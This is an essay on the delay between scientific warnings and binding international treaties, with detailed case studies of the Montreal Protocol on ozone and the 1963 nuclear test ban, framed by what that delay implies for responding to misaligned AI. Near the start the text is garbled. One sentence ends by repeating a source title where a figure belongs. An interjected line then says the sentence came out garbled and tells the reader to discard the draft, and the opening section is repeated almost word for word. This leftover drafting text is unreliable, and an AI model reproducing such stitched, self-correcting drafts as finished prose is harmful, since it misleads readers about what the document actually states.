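# How long states take to turn scientific warnings into binding international action, and what that implies for misaligned AI

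## What is measured between a warning and its effect?

States deal with dangers that cross borders mainly through treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates rights and duties under international law. Scientists have often spotted such dangers well before any treaty existed. They publish a finding, colleagues test it, an official body endorses it, diplomats negotiate and parliaments vote. Then a factory or an army may have to change what it does. Damage to the ozone layer, nuclear tests in the atmosphere, acid rain, climate change and pandemics have each followed some version of this sequence, at very different speeds.

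A treaty comes too late if the danger grows faster than diplomats work. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, a study of 61 environmental treaties among European countries, Korula (1992) warned that damage can become irreversible while a finished agreement awaits approval by enough governments. The response window is the time between a clear warning and the point after which action no longer helps. Historical cases can provide estimates of how long governments take, but the length of the window depends on the danger.

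Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such systems became dangerous quickly, the response window might be a few years or less, which is short by the standards of treaty-making. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* puts the time from a moment of broad alarm to a signed agreement at *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*

 

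That last sentence came out garbled, so please discard the draft above. The complete section follows.

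## What is measured between a warning and its effect?

States deal with dangers that cross borders mainly through treaties, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) defines as written agreements between states or international organisations that create rights and duties under international law. Scientists have often spotted such dangers well before any treaty existed. They publish a finding, colleagues test it, an official body endorses it, diplomats negotiate and parliaments vote. A factory or an army may then have to change what it does. States have gone through some version of this sequence for ozone depletion, atmospheric nuclear tests, acid rain, climate change and pandemics, at very different speeds.

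A treaty comes too late if the danger grows faster than diplomats work. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, a study of 61 environmental treaties among European countries, Korula (1992) warned that damage can become irreversible while a negotiated agreement waits for enough governments to approve it. The response window is the time between a clear warning and the point after which action no longer helps. We can estimate from history how long governments take, but the length of the window depends on the danger.

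Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such systems became dangerous quickly, governments might have a few years or less to respond, which is short by the standards of treaty-making. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* gives a guess of about four years from a moment of broad alarm to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. That guess assumes that fear would make governments negotiate unusually fast, and it doesn't include any time between signature and a real effect.

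### The timeline

Seven dates mark the path from a warning to its effect. The last column of the table gives dates for an invented case, a factory chemical that poisons lakes in several countries.

| Point | Meaning | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | The earliest published finding that identifies a harm and a plausible mechanism for it | 1960 |
| Consensus warning | The first endorsement of that finding by a national academy, an official assessment or an intergovernmental body | 1968 |
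| Start of negotiations | Governments begin formal talks on a treaty | 1971 |
| Signature | Governments sign the finished text | 1976 |
| Entry into force | The treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it | 1979 |
| Change in behaviour | Use of the chemical measurably falls | 1983 |
| Change in the danger | The lakes measurably recover | 1995 |

The total delay is a sum of three parts:

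total delay = (signature − warning) + (entry into force − signature) + (effect − entry into force)

In the invented case, the time from the first warning to the fall in use is 16 + 3 + 4 = 23 years, and the time from the first warning to the recovery of the lakes is 16 + 3 + 16 = 35 years. Measured from the consensus warning, these times are 15 and 27 years. All four answers are defensible, and the longest is more than twice the shortest, so a claim that "it took 20 years" means little without the start and end points.

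The middle dates cancel, so the total is the effect date minus the warning date. Splitting it up is still useful because something different takes up the time in each part. The first bracket, the warning-to-treaty interval, covers the scientific argument and the diplomacy. In the invented case, 11 of its 16 years passed before negotiations began. The other two brackets make up the treaty-to-effect interval. Legislatures account for much of the wait for entry into force. The last bracket depends on engineering and nature, since a lake may need years to clear even if everyone complies. This bracket can also be negative. If the factories had switched chemicals in 1978, a year before the treaty took force, it would be −1.

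Now suppose that the fish in these lakes could have recovered only if use of the chemical fell by 1980. Governments would have had 12 years from the consensus warning to respond. They signed the treaty four years before the deadline and it took force one year before, but use of the chemical did not fall until three years after.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Getting to the negotiating table can take longer than negotiating, according to *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021), which draws partly on first-hand experience of such talks. Mercury is a good example. Research from the 1950s onwards revealed how methylmercury affects the developing brain. The governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme ordered a global assessment in 2001, and Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty in 2003. Negotiations began in 2010, after roughly half a century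 of evidence, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention about three years later, in 2013. Public scandal can start talks much sooner. A Swiss-based company's toxic waste caused an outcry in Italy in 1986, Switzerland and two other countries proposed talks the next year, and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed in 1989.

In negotiations, the default rule lets a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. But Kummer Peiry reports that environmental negotiators nearly always work by consensus, which allows a small group of countries, or one powerful country, to block the outcome. Deadlines seem to help somewhat. Kummer Peiry lists five negotiations that had a deadline, and four met it. But the sample is small, and governments may set deadlines mainly where they already expect to agree.

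After adoption fixes a treaty's wording, governments can sign it. Under most modern treaties with many parties, a state that signs has not yet accepted the treaty's obligations. It must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. Korula adds that lawyers often cannot tell which acts would count, and that signatories do not have to take any positive step to comply. Some treaties do bind on signature alone, but the United Nations handbook on final clauses (the closing articles that govern joining and starting dates) describes this as rare among modern treaties with many parties.

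Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty's obligations. Treaties leave time between signature and ratification so that governments can win approval at home and pass the laws they need to comply. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify, and the Senate has rejected some agreements and attached conditions to others. A state has no legal duty to ratify a treaty it has signed. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

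Most treaties with many parties enter into force only after ratifications reach a set threshold, which varies widely. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two states, the 2003 tobacco convention needed 40, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60. Some treaties also require the ratifying states to account for a certain share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on ozone required states that accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires all of 44 named states, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force. Once a treaty meets its threshold, there is a waiting period, usually between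 30 days and 12 months.

Negotiators choosing these numbers have to weigh speed against participation. A low threshold gets a treaty into force quickly, perhaps without the countries that cause the problem. A demanding one includes those countries from the start, but the United Nations notes that such conditions normally delay entry into force. The resulting waits differ by years. The convention against anti-personnel mines opened for signature in December 1997 and took force in March 1999. The Law of the Sea convention of 1982 took force in November 1994. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the general rules on all these steps, took ten years and eight months.

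States can partly avoid the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The mines convention let each state apply the convention's central ban this way when it ratified. But a state can normally end provisional application at any time by giving notice.

Governments often split one agreement into two treaties, which further complicates the measurement. The first, a framework convention, sets general duties and creates a forum for later talks, but usually sets no numerical limits. The second, a protocol, is a later treaty under that convention with specific obligations, such as emission cuts. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, points out that the law has no fixed definition or model of a framework convention, so readers can't tell from the label alone how strict a given convention is. The secretariat of the United Nations climate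 convention (UNFCCC) explained in a 1996 paper that a protocol also differs from an amendment, which changes the text of an existing treaty.

*Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) argues that splitting a treaty into a framework convention and later protocols saves time, because states need not settle everything in one document and smaller pieces are easier to agree on. The United Nations likewise says that protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. But Kummer Peiry observes that governments take this route when they cannot yet agree on concrete measures. An early framework convention may therefore mean that states are moving quickly or that they are deadlocked. Each protocol also needs its own signatures, ratifications and entry into force.

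### The dating rules

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, compared fourteen hazards in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It asked each case's author for the date of the first credible scientific warning and then for the main actions or failures to act. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, concluded that effective action often came years or decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century after. In the extreme example, asbestos, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the harm from the dust in 1898, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998.

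Those fourteen cases mostly concern regulation in general. For international agreements the rules have to be a little tighter, and the same ones apply to ozone, nuclear tests, acid rain, climate and pandemics:

- Each case gets both a first warning and a consensus warning, and each interval carries a label that shows which of them it starts from.
- The treaty date is the date of signature, or of adoption where states do not sign. Entry into force has its own date.
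- Only obligations under international law count as binding action. Titles are a poor guide to this, since some "declarations" bind and others, such as the Rio Declaration of 1992, do not.
- The first binding duty stays apart from the first binding limit. A duty may be as general as cooperating on research. A limit is a number or a ban that a state can be caught breaking.
- Effects get two dates, one for behaviour and one for the danger itself.

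Separating duties from limits matters most where a framework convention came first. Counting the convention as the treaty makes governments look quicker to impose limits than they were, while counting only the protocol ignores the forum that made it possible. The rule that only binding obligations count also excludes voluntary measures, which sometimes work. International guidelines on trade in pesticides and other chemicals had operated successfully for ten years before governments began to turn them into a treaty.

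Each case needs two warning dates because people disagree about how much proof is enough. The European Environment Agency's editors describe a range of standards, from scientifically based suspicion up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 1849 the London physician John Snow published evidence that polluted water spread cholera. The General Board of Health still saw no reason to believe it in 1854, and the bacterium was not discovered until thirty years after that. Snow was right, so the first warning dates from 1849, but an official in 1854 who followed the best-regarded medical opinion would have dismissed him. Even the first date can be disputed. The agency dated the warning about ozone-destroying chemicals to 1974 but allowed that scientists might have missed earlier clues.

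Hindsight affects the choice of cases as well. The agency wanted to include false alarms, where governments acted on a warning that turned out to be wrong. It invited industry representatives to submit some but found none it considered sound enough to use. The five dangers compared under these rules also proved real, which makes every year before action look like a year lost. Governments did not know this at the time and spent some of those years finding out whether the warnings were true.

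## How long did it take to protect the ozone layer?

In 1974, scientists published the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases that destroy ozone. Governments agreed on binding limits 13 years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer, a thin layer of gas mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Ozone over Antarctica may not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

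### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foams, because they don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Unfortunately this also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through two reactions:

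Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The second uses up a loose oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone, and frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another chemical captures it, so even fairly small amounts of CFCs matter.

The losses over Antarctica are much more sudden, and *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* explains why. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that don't destroy ozone. In the polar winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air inside it, which gets cold enough for clouds to form. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release their chlorine. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys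 ozone over a huge area, causing the seasonal loss known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, because the early models didn't include reactions on cloud surfaces.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the basic mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone in *Nature* in June 1974. They relied on laboratory data, a calculation, and James Lovelock's finding that CFCs were building up in the air, but had no measurements of ozone loss. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their main conclusion. It estimated that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20%. But it advised that the government could wait up to two years for better evidence before regulating.

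Some governments acted alone. In 1978 Sweden announced a ban on CFCs in most spray cans and the United States issued its own. Canada and Norway also restricted them. In 1980 the European Community chose a weaker policy, which combined a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols with a cap on the capacity to produce the two main CFCs. World production of those two gases fell for several years after 1974, well before any treaty, but growth in other uses later offset the decline, and production was rising again by 1983.

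Treaty talks began in January 1982, and the negotiators soon split into two camps. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later pointed out in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each side was proposing what it had already done at home. The science also added little pressure. The academy's estimates of the eventual ozone loss had risen to 16.5% in 1979 but fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, so a diplomat following them could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

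The result was the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention that obliges states to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures" but limits no chemical. The conference also passed a resolution calling for talks on a CFC protocol, with 1987 as the target date. Those talks opened in December 1986 and finished in Montreal nine months later.

| Event | Date | Years after first warning |
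|---|---|---|
| First warning (Molina and Rowland) | June 1974 | 0 |
| Consensus warning (US National Academy of Sciences) | September 1976 | 2.2 |
| Treaty negotiations begin | January 1982 | 7.6 |
| First binding duty (Vienna Convention) | March 1985 | 10.7 |
| Paper reporting the Antarctic ozone hole | May 1985 | 10.9 |
| First binding limit (Montreal Protocol) | September 1987 | 13.2 |
| Montreal Protocol enters into force | January 1989 | 14.5 |
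| London Amendment | June 1990 | 16.0 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | November 1992 | 18.4 |

Governments took 8.5 years from the consensus warning to agree on a general duty to protect the ozone layer, in the Vienna Convention, and 11 years to agree on binding limits, in the Montreal Protocol. More than five of those 11 years passed before formal talks started. Ratification was quicker. The Protocol entered into force less than 16 months after it was signed. The Convention took three and a half years, and was not yet in force when governments signed the Protocol under it.

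### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention almost eight weeks before Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole on 16 May 1985. They reported that spring ozone over the Halley research station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1970s. The popular account, in which the discovery alarmed governments into banning the chemicals responsible, therefore cannot explain the convention.

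Montreal is a harder case, since its negotiators all knew about the hole. But they did not know what caused it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others a change in air circulation, and others the solar cycle. Benedick wrote that the negotiators therefore deliberately left the hole out of their discussions and worked from models of gradual, global ozone loss. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, which is strong evidence that chlorine was the cause. The scientists released their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

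Benedick's account may be too simple. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the hole influenced the talks even though it was formally excluded from them, because it made sudden, unforeseen damage easy to imagine and so made precaution easier to defend. This seems plausible, since satellite pictures of the hole were in the news while governments were deciding their positions, and negotiators could not easily have ignored them. Still, the United States had been pushing for international controls for years, and the resolution that set the 1987 target predates the paper that reported the hole. The hole therefore did not start the process, but it probably helped make the Montreal Protocol stronger.

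The ozone hole's effect on later decisions is much clearer. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced the same month that it would stop making them. Governments had this evidence when they negotiated the 1990 amendment.

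### What the 1987 text required

The original Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it by 20% from July 1993, and cut it by half from July 1998. They had to freeze their consumption of halons from 1992, but did not have to cut it. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

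A gas that lasts for about a century keeps building up even if its use is halved. Suppose factories and appliances release an amount each year equal to 5% of what is already in the air, and natural processes remove 1%. The total then grows by 4% a year. If releases are halved, it still grows by 1.5% a year, and it stops growing only if they fall by 80%. These round numbers are close to the real ones for CFC-12, a common refrigerant. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calculated that emissions of CFC-12 would have to fall by 75 to 85% to hold its concentration steady.

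In June 1990, governments adopted the London Amendment and related decisions, which replaced the cuts in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000. They also added two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the CFC deadline for industrialised countries to 1996 and added more chemicals, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using to replace CFCs. They could bring deadlines forward without new ratification, through an adjustment procedure. Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

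Projections of future chlorine levels first turned downwards with the Copenhagen changes, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, a guide published with the treaty's scientific assessments. The first binding limit came after 13 years, but limits strict enough to solve the problem took more than 18. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that the treaty's members are still completing the phase-out of HCFCs. In November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

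### Production, chlorine, ozone

The effects came in stages, with long gaps between them. World production of CFCs peaked in the late 1980s and then fell steeply. Global emissions of ozone-depleting substances have declined since 1990, according to *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries*, although old refrigerators and foams keep leaking for decades. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have now phased out 99.5% of these substances.

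Chlorine and bromine levels over Antarctica lagged by about a decade. They peaked around 2000, 13 years after the Montreal Protocol, and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because only natural breakdown removes the gases, and a treaty cannot speed that up.

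Ozone has barely begun to recover. Averaged over most of the globe, it was 2% below its 1964–1980 average in 2017–2020 and had risen by only about 0.3% per decade since 1996, according to figures in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. In 2016, 42 years after the first warning and 29 years after the Protocol, Susan Solomon and colleagues published the first strong evidence of healing over Antarctica. They found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and attributed more than half of this to falling chlorine.

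It took so long partly because the ozone hole varies so much with the weather that a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

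The 2022 assessment by WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may soon change, because a 2026 edition is in progress. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) contains its executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

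The recovery dates are uncertain for other reasons too. If global ozone kept rising at 0.3% per decade, it would need more than 60 years to make up a 2% loss. The projection for 2040 has a slightly easier target, the 1980 level, but it also depends on recovery speeding up. Greenhouse gases should contribute to this by cooling the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. Ozone changes very slowly towards the end of a recovery, so a tiny difference in the amount can move the return date by years. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* therefore recommends asking how much of the recovery will be complete by a given year. By the usual measures, the first year without an ozone hole will very likely come well before the average return date.

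A gap in the treaty could also delay recovery. Its limits do not apply to feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 3.6% escapes and that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, to about 2073. Even without the extra emissions, the paper's recovery date would be about 2066, much later than the 2040 in the official assessment, so the length of the delay is more useful than the end date, which is not comparable with the official one.

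### The world avoided

Since ozone has recovered so little, most of the treaty's benefit is the damage it prevented. Newman and colleagues estimated this damage in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), using a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another. They let ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In this simulation the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the tropical lower stratosphere became cold enough for the cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and almost all the ozone there disappeared within about five years. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

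Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) estimated what the treaty had already prevented by running a model with the actual weather of recent years but the same 3% growth in the chemicals. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger, and the cold winter of 2011 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic, much closer to where people live.

Both studies assume that without the Protocol nobody would have done anything. That is doubtful, given the aerosol bans of the 1970s, and more so as the simulated damage grows. The results therefore describe unregulated growth, and the Protocol accounts for only part of the difference. They also show roughly how long governments had to respond. In the 2009 simulation the worst losses came after 2050, about 75 years after the first warning, so a treaty that took 13 years and then needed two rounds of strengthening was still in time. But a government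 that watched only the tropical lower stratosphere would have seen little change until a few years before the ozone there vanished.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The most serious known violation of the Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its atmospheric concentration should have fallen steadily. Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA reported in May 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. Their measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

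Finding the source took another year. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam manufacturers in China who admitted to using CFC-11. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough to detect them.

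Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Two studies published in February 2021 showed that global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below the 2014–2018 average, roughly where they had been before the rise. Detecting the violation and publishing the evidence therefore took about five years, and stopping most of it took about another year. Part of the five years was hard to avoid. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, and shifting winds can be mistaken for a change in emissions, so the scientists needed several years of data to be confident.

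Better monitoring coverage would shorten the search next time. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they acknowledged that the issue was important but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

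## How long did it take to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, about nine years after the first published warning that fallout from such tests would harm people. The first binding limits on CFCs took about four years longer to follow the first warning about them. The final talks on the test ban took only ten days, but they came after almost five years of failed negotiations on a ban that would also have covered underground tests. France and China never signed, and the last nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was a Chinese test in 1980.

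### How fallout reaches bones and teeth

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. These return to the ground as fallout. According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations radiation committee (UNSCEAR), about half of the strontium and caesium from a ground-level test lands within a few thousand kilometres. The rest travels much further. Large bombs push debris into the stratosphere, where it typically stays for three months to two years before it sinks and rain washes it out. Most tests took place in the northern hemisphere, and until the mid-1960s about five times as much strontium-90 fell there as in the southern hemisphere.

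Strontium-90 worried scientists most. It has a half-life of about 29 years, so it stays in the soil for decades, and it behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet*, written for parents in St. Louis, explained that plants absorb both elements from the soil, cows eat the plants, and both end up in milk, which supplied about half of the strontium-90 in people's diets. The body then builds strontium-90 into bones and teeth. In bone, it irradiates the marrow for years, which can cause leukaemia. Children take up more of it because their bones are growing.

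Iodine-131 also reaches people through milk, but it collects in the thyroid gland. Its half-life is only eight days, so it mainly affects people near the test site. UNSCEAR describes a study of 3,545 people who lived near the Nevada test site. The five with the highest thyroid doses had all drunk milk from a family goat.

### The warnings

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was far more powerful than its designers expected. Heavy fallout landed on 82 people at Rongelap and Ailinginae atolls and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The fishermen received between 1.7 and 6 sieverts, enough to cause severe radiation sickness, and one of them died that September. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

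Bravo showed what fallout could do at close range. In September 1954, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant warned in *Science* that fallout would harm people everywhere. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had said that the radiation from tests was too weak to hurt anyone. Sturtevant replied that even small doses cause mutations, so the bombs already exploded would cause defects in future generations. September 1954 seems the best date for the first warning, although geneticists had known since the 1920s that radiation causes mutations. Counting from Bravo instead would add only six months.

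In June 1956, the genetics committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that any dose of radiation causes some harmful mutations, but that fallout had so far exposed Americans to much less radiation than medical X-rays. The chemist Linus Pauling then organised a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. UNSCEAR, which the General Assembly had created in December 1955, published its first report in August 1958. It listed an end to contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health. According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), that report laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty.

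Scientists disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm, and about how to describe a tiny risk to a huge number of people. UNSCEAR later estimated that the average person received 0.11 millisieverts from fallout in 1963, the worst year, which is about a twentieth of the annual dose from natural sources. Radiation-protection bodies usually assume a risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert, however small the dose. On that assumption, fallout in 1963 gave the average person a 1 in 180,000 chance of dying of cancer, or about 18,000 deaths among the world's 3.2 billion people. The true figure could be zero if there is a safe dose. An official who called the risk negligible and a campaigner who spoke of thousands of deaths could both have been using the same numbers.

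| Event | Date | Years after first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (Sturtevant) | September 1954 | 0 |
| Consensus warning (US National Academy of Sciences) | June 1956 | 1.8 |
| First UNSCEAR report | August 1958 | 3.9 |
| Treaty negotiations begin | October 1958 | 4.1 |
| Moscow talks open | July 1963 | 8.8 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed | August 1963 | 8.9 |
| Treaty enters into force | October 1963 | 9.1 |
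| Last French test in the atmosphere | September 1974 | 20.0 |
| Last test in the atmosphere by any country | October 1980 | 26.1 |

The treaty came just over seven years after the consensus warning and five years after the first endorsement by an international body, in 1958.

### The quarrel over underground tests

The Soviet Union had proposed an end to testing in May 1955, as part of a larger disarmament plan, but Western governments wanted proof that nobody could cheat. In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether a ban could be policed. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships could detect most explosions. Tests in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris and make sound waves that instruments can pick up far away. Underground tests were harder because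 they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. The experts thought they could not always tell the two apart from seismic records, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

Negotiations on a treaty began on 31 October 1958, and after two final Soviet tests in early November, all three nuclear powers stopped testing. No treaty required them to keep to this informal moratorium.

The talks soon ran into trouble over inspections. In January 1959, American officials presented data from new underground tests, which suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about detecting such tests. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

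By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, three inspections would check 6% of them and seven would check 14%. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious ones, so the chance of catching a cheat would be higher than these percentages, but neither quota would have reassured someone who expected the other side to cheat.

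Meanwhile the moratorium had collapsed. France, which had taken no part in it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962. By total explosive power, 1962 and 1961 were the two heaviest years of atmospheric testing ever. One Soviet bomb yielded 50 megatons, more than a tenth of the total from all atmospheric tests. The moratorium kept fallout down for almost three years, but the testing that followed probably cancelled much of the benefit.

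### Ten days in Moscow

In a speech on 2 July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban that left out underground tests. American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow on 15 July. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told them at the first meeting that he would accept no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. They said their governments would prefer a complete ban but would accept one covering "three environments without inspection, as a first step".

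Once the negotiators excluded underground tests, they no longer needed inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out. They still had to settle some legal questions, such as how a state could withdraw and how countries that did not recognise each other could join the same treaty. They initialled the text on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, 21 days after the talks opened. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

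Only the three original parties had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect. The US Senate gave its consent in September by 80 votes to 19. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature, compared with almost 16 months for the Montreal Protocol.

The ten days of negotiation that produced this treaty followed years of proposals. The United States proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959 and again, with Britain, in September 1961. In August 1962 the two governments presented a full draft. The Soviet government rejected all three offers, but the 1962 draft became the basis for the Moscow text. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says that years of discussion had resolved most of the disagreements beforehand.

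The usual explanation for the change in the Soviet answer between August 1962 and July 1963 is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The science of fallout was much the same on both dates, so it cannot explain the change. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that the crisis left President Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known". Kennedy also hoped that a ban would make it harder for more countries to develop nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was falling out with China, which was working on its own bomb. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose from a ban than a year earlier. The warnings about fallout probably do explain why governments wanted a test ban at all, and why the atmosphere was the part they could agree on.

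### The baby teeth

The best-known evidence about fallout came from children's teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. The physician Louise Zibold Reiss directed the survey, and Washington University's dental school measured the strontium-90 in the teeth.

Teeth are useful because the crown of a baby tooth forms around birth and changes little afterwards, whereas living bone constantly replaces its minerals. The crown preserves a record of how much strontium-90 the mother and baby were taking in when it formed.

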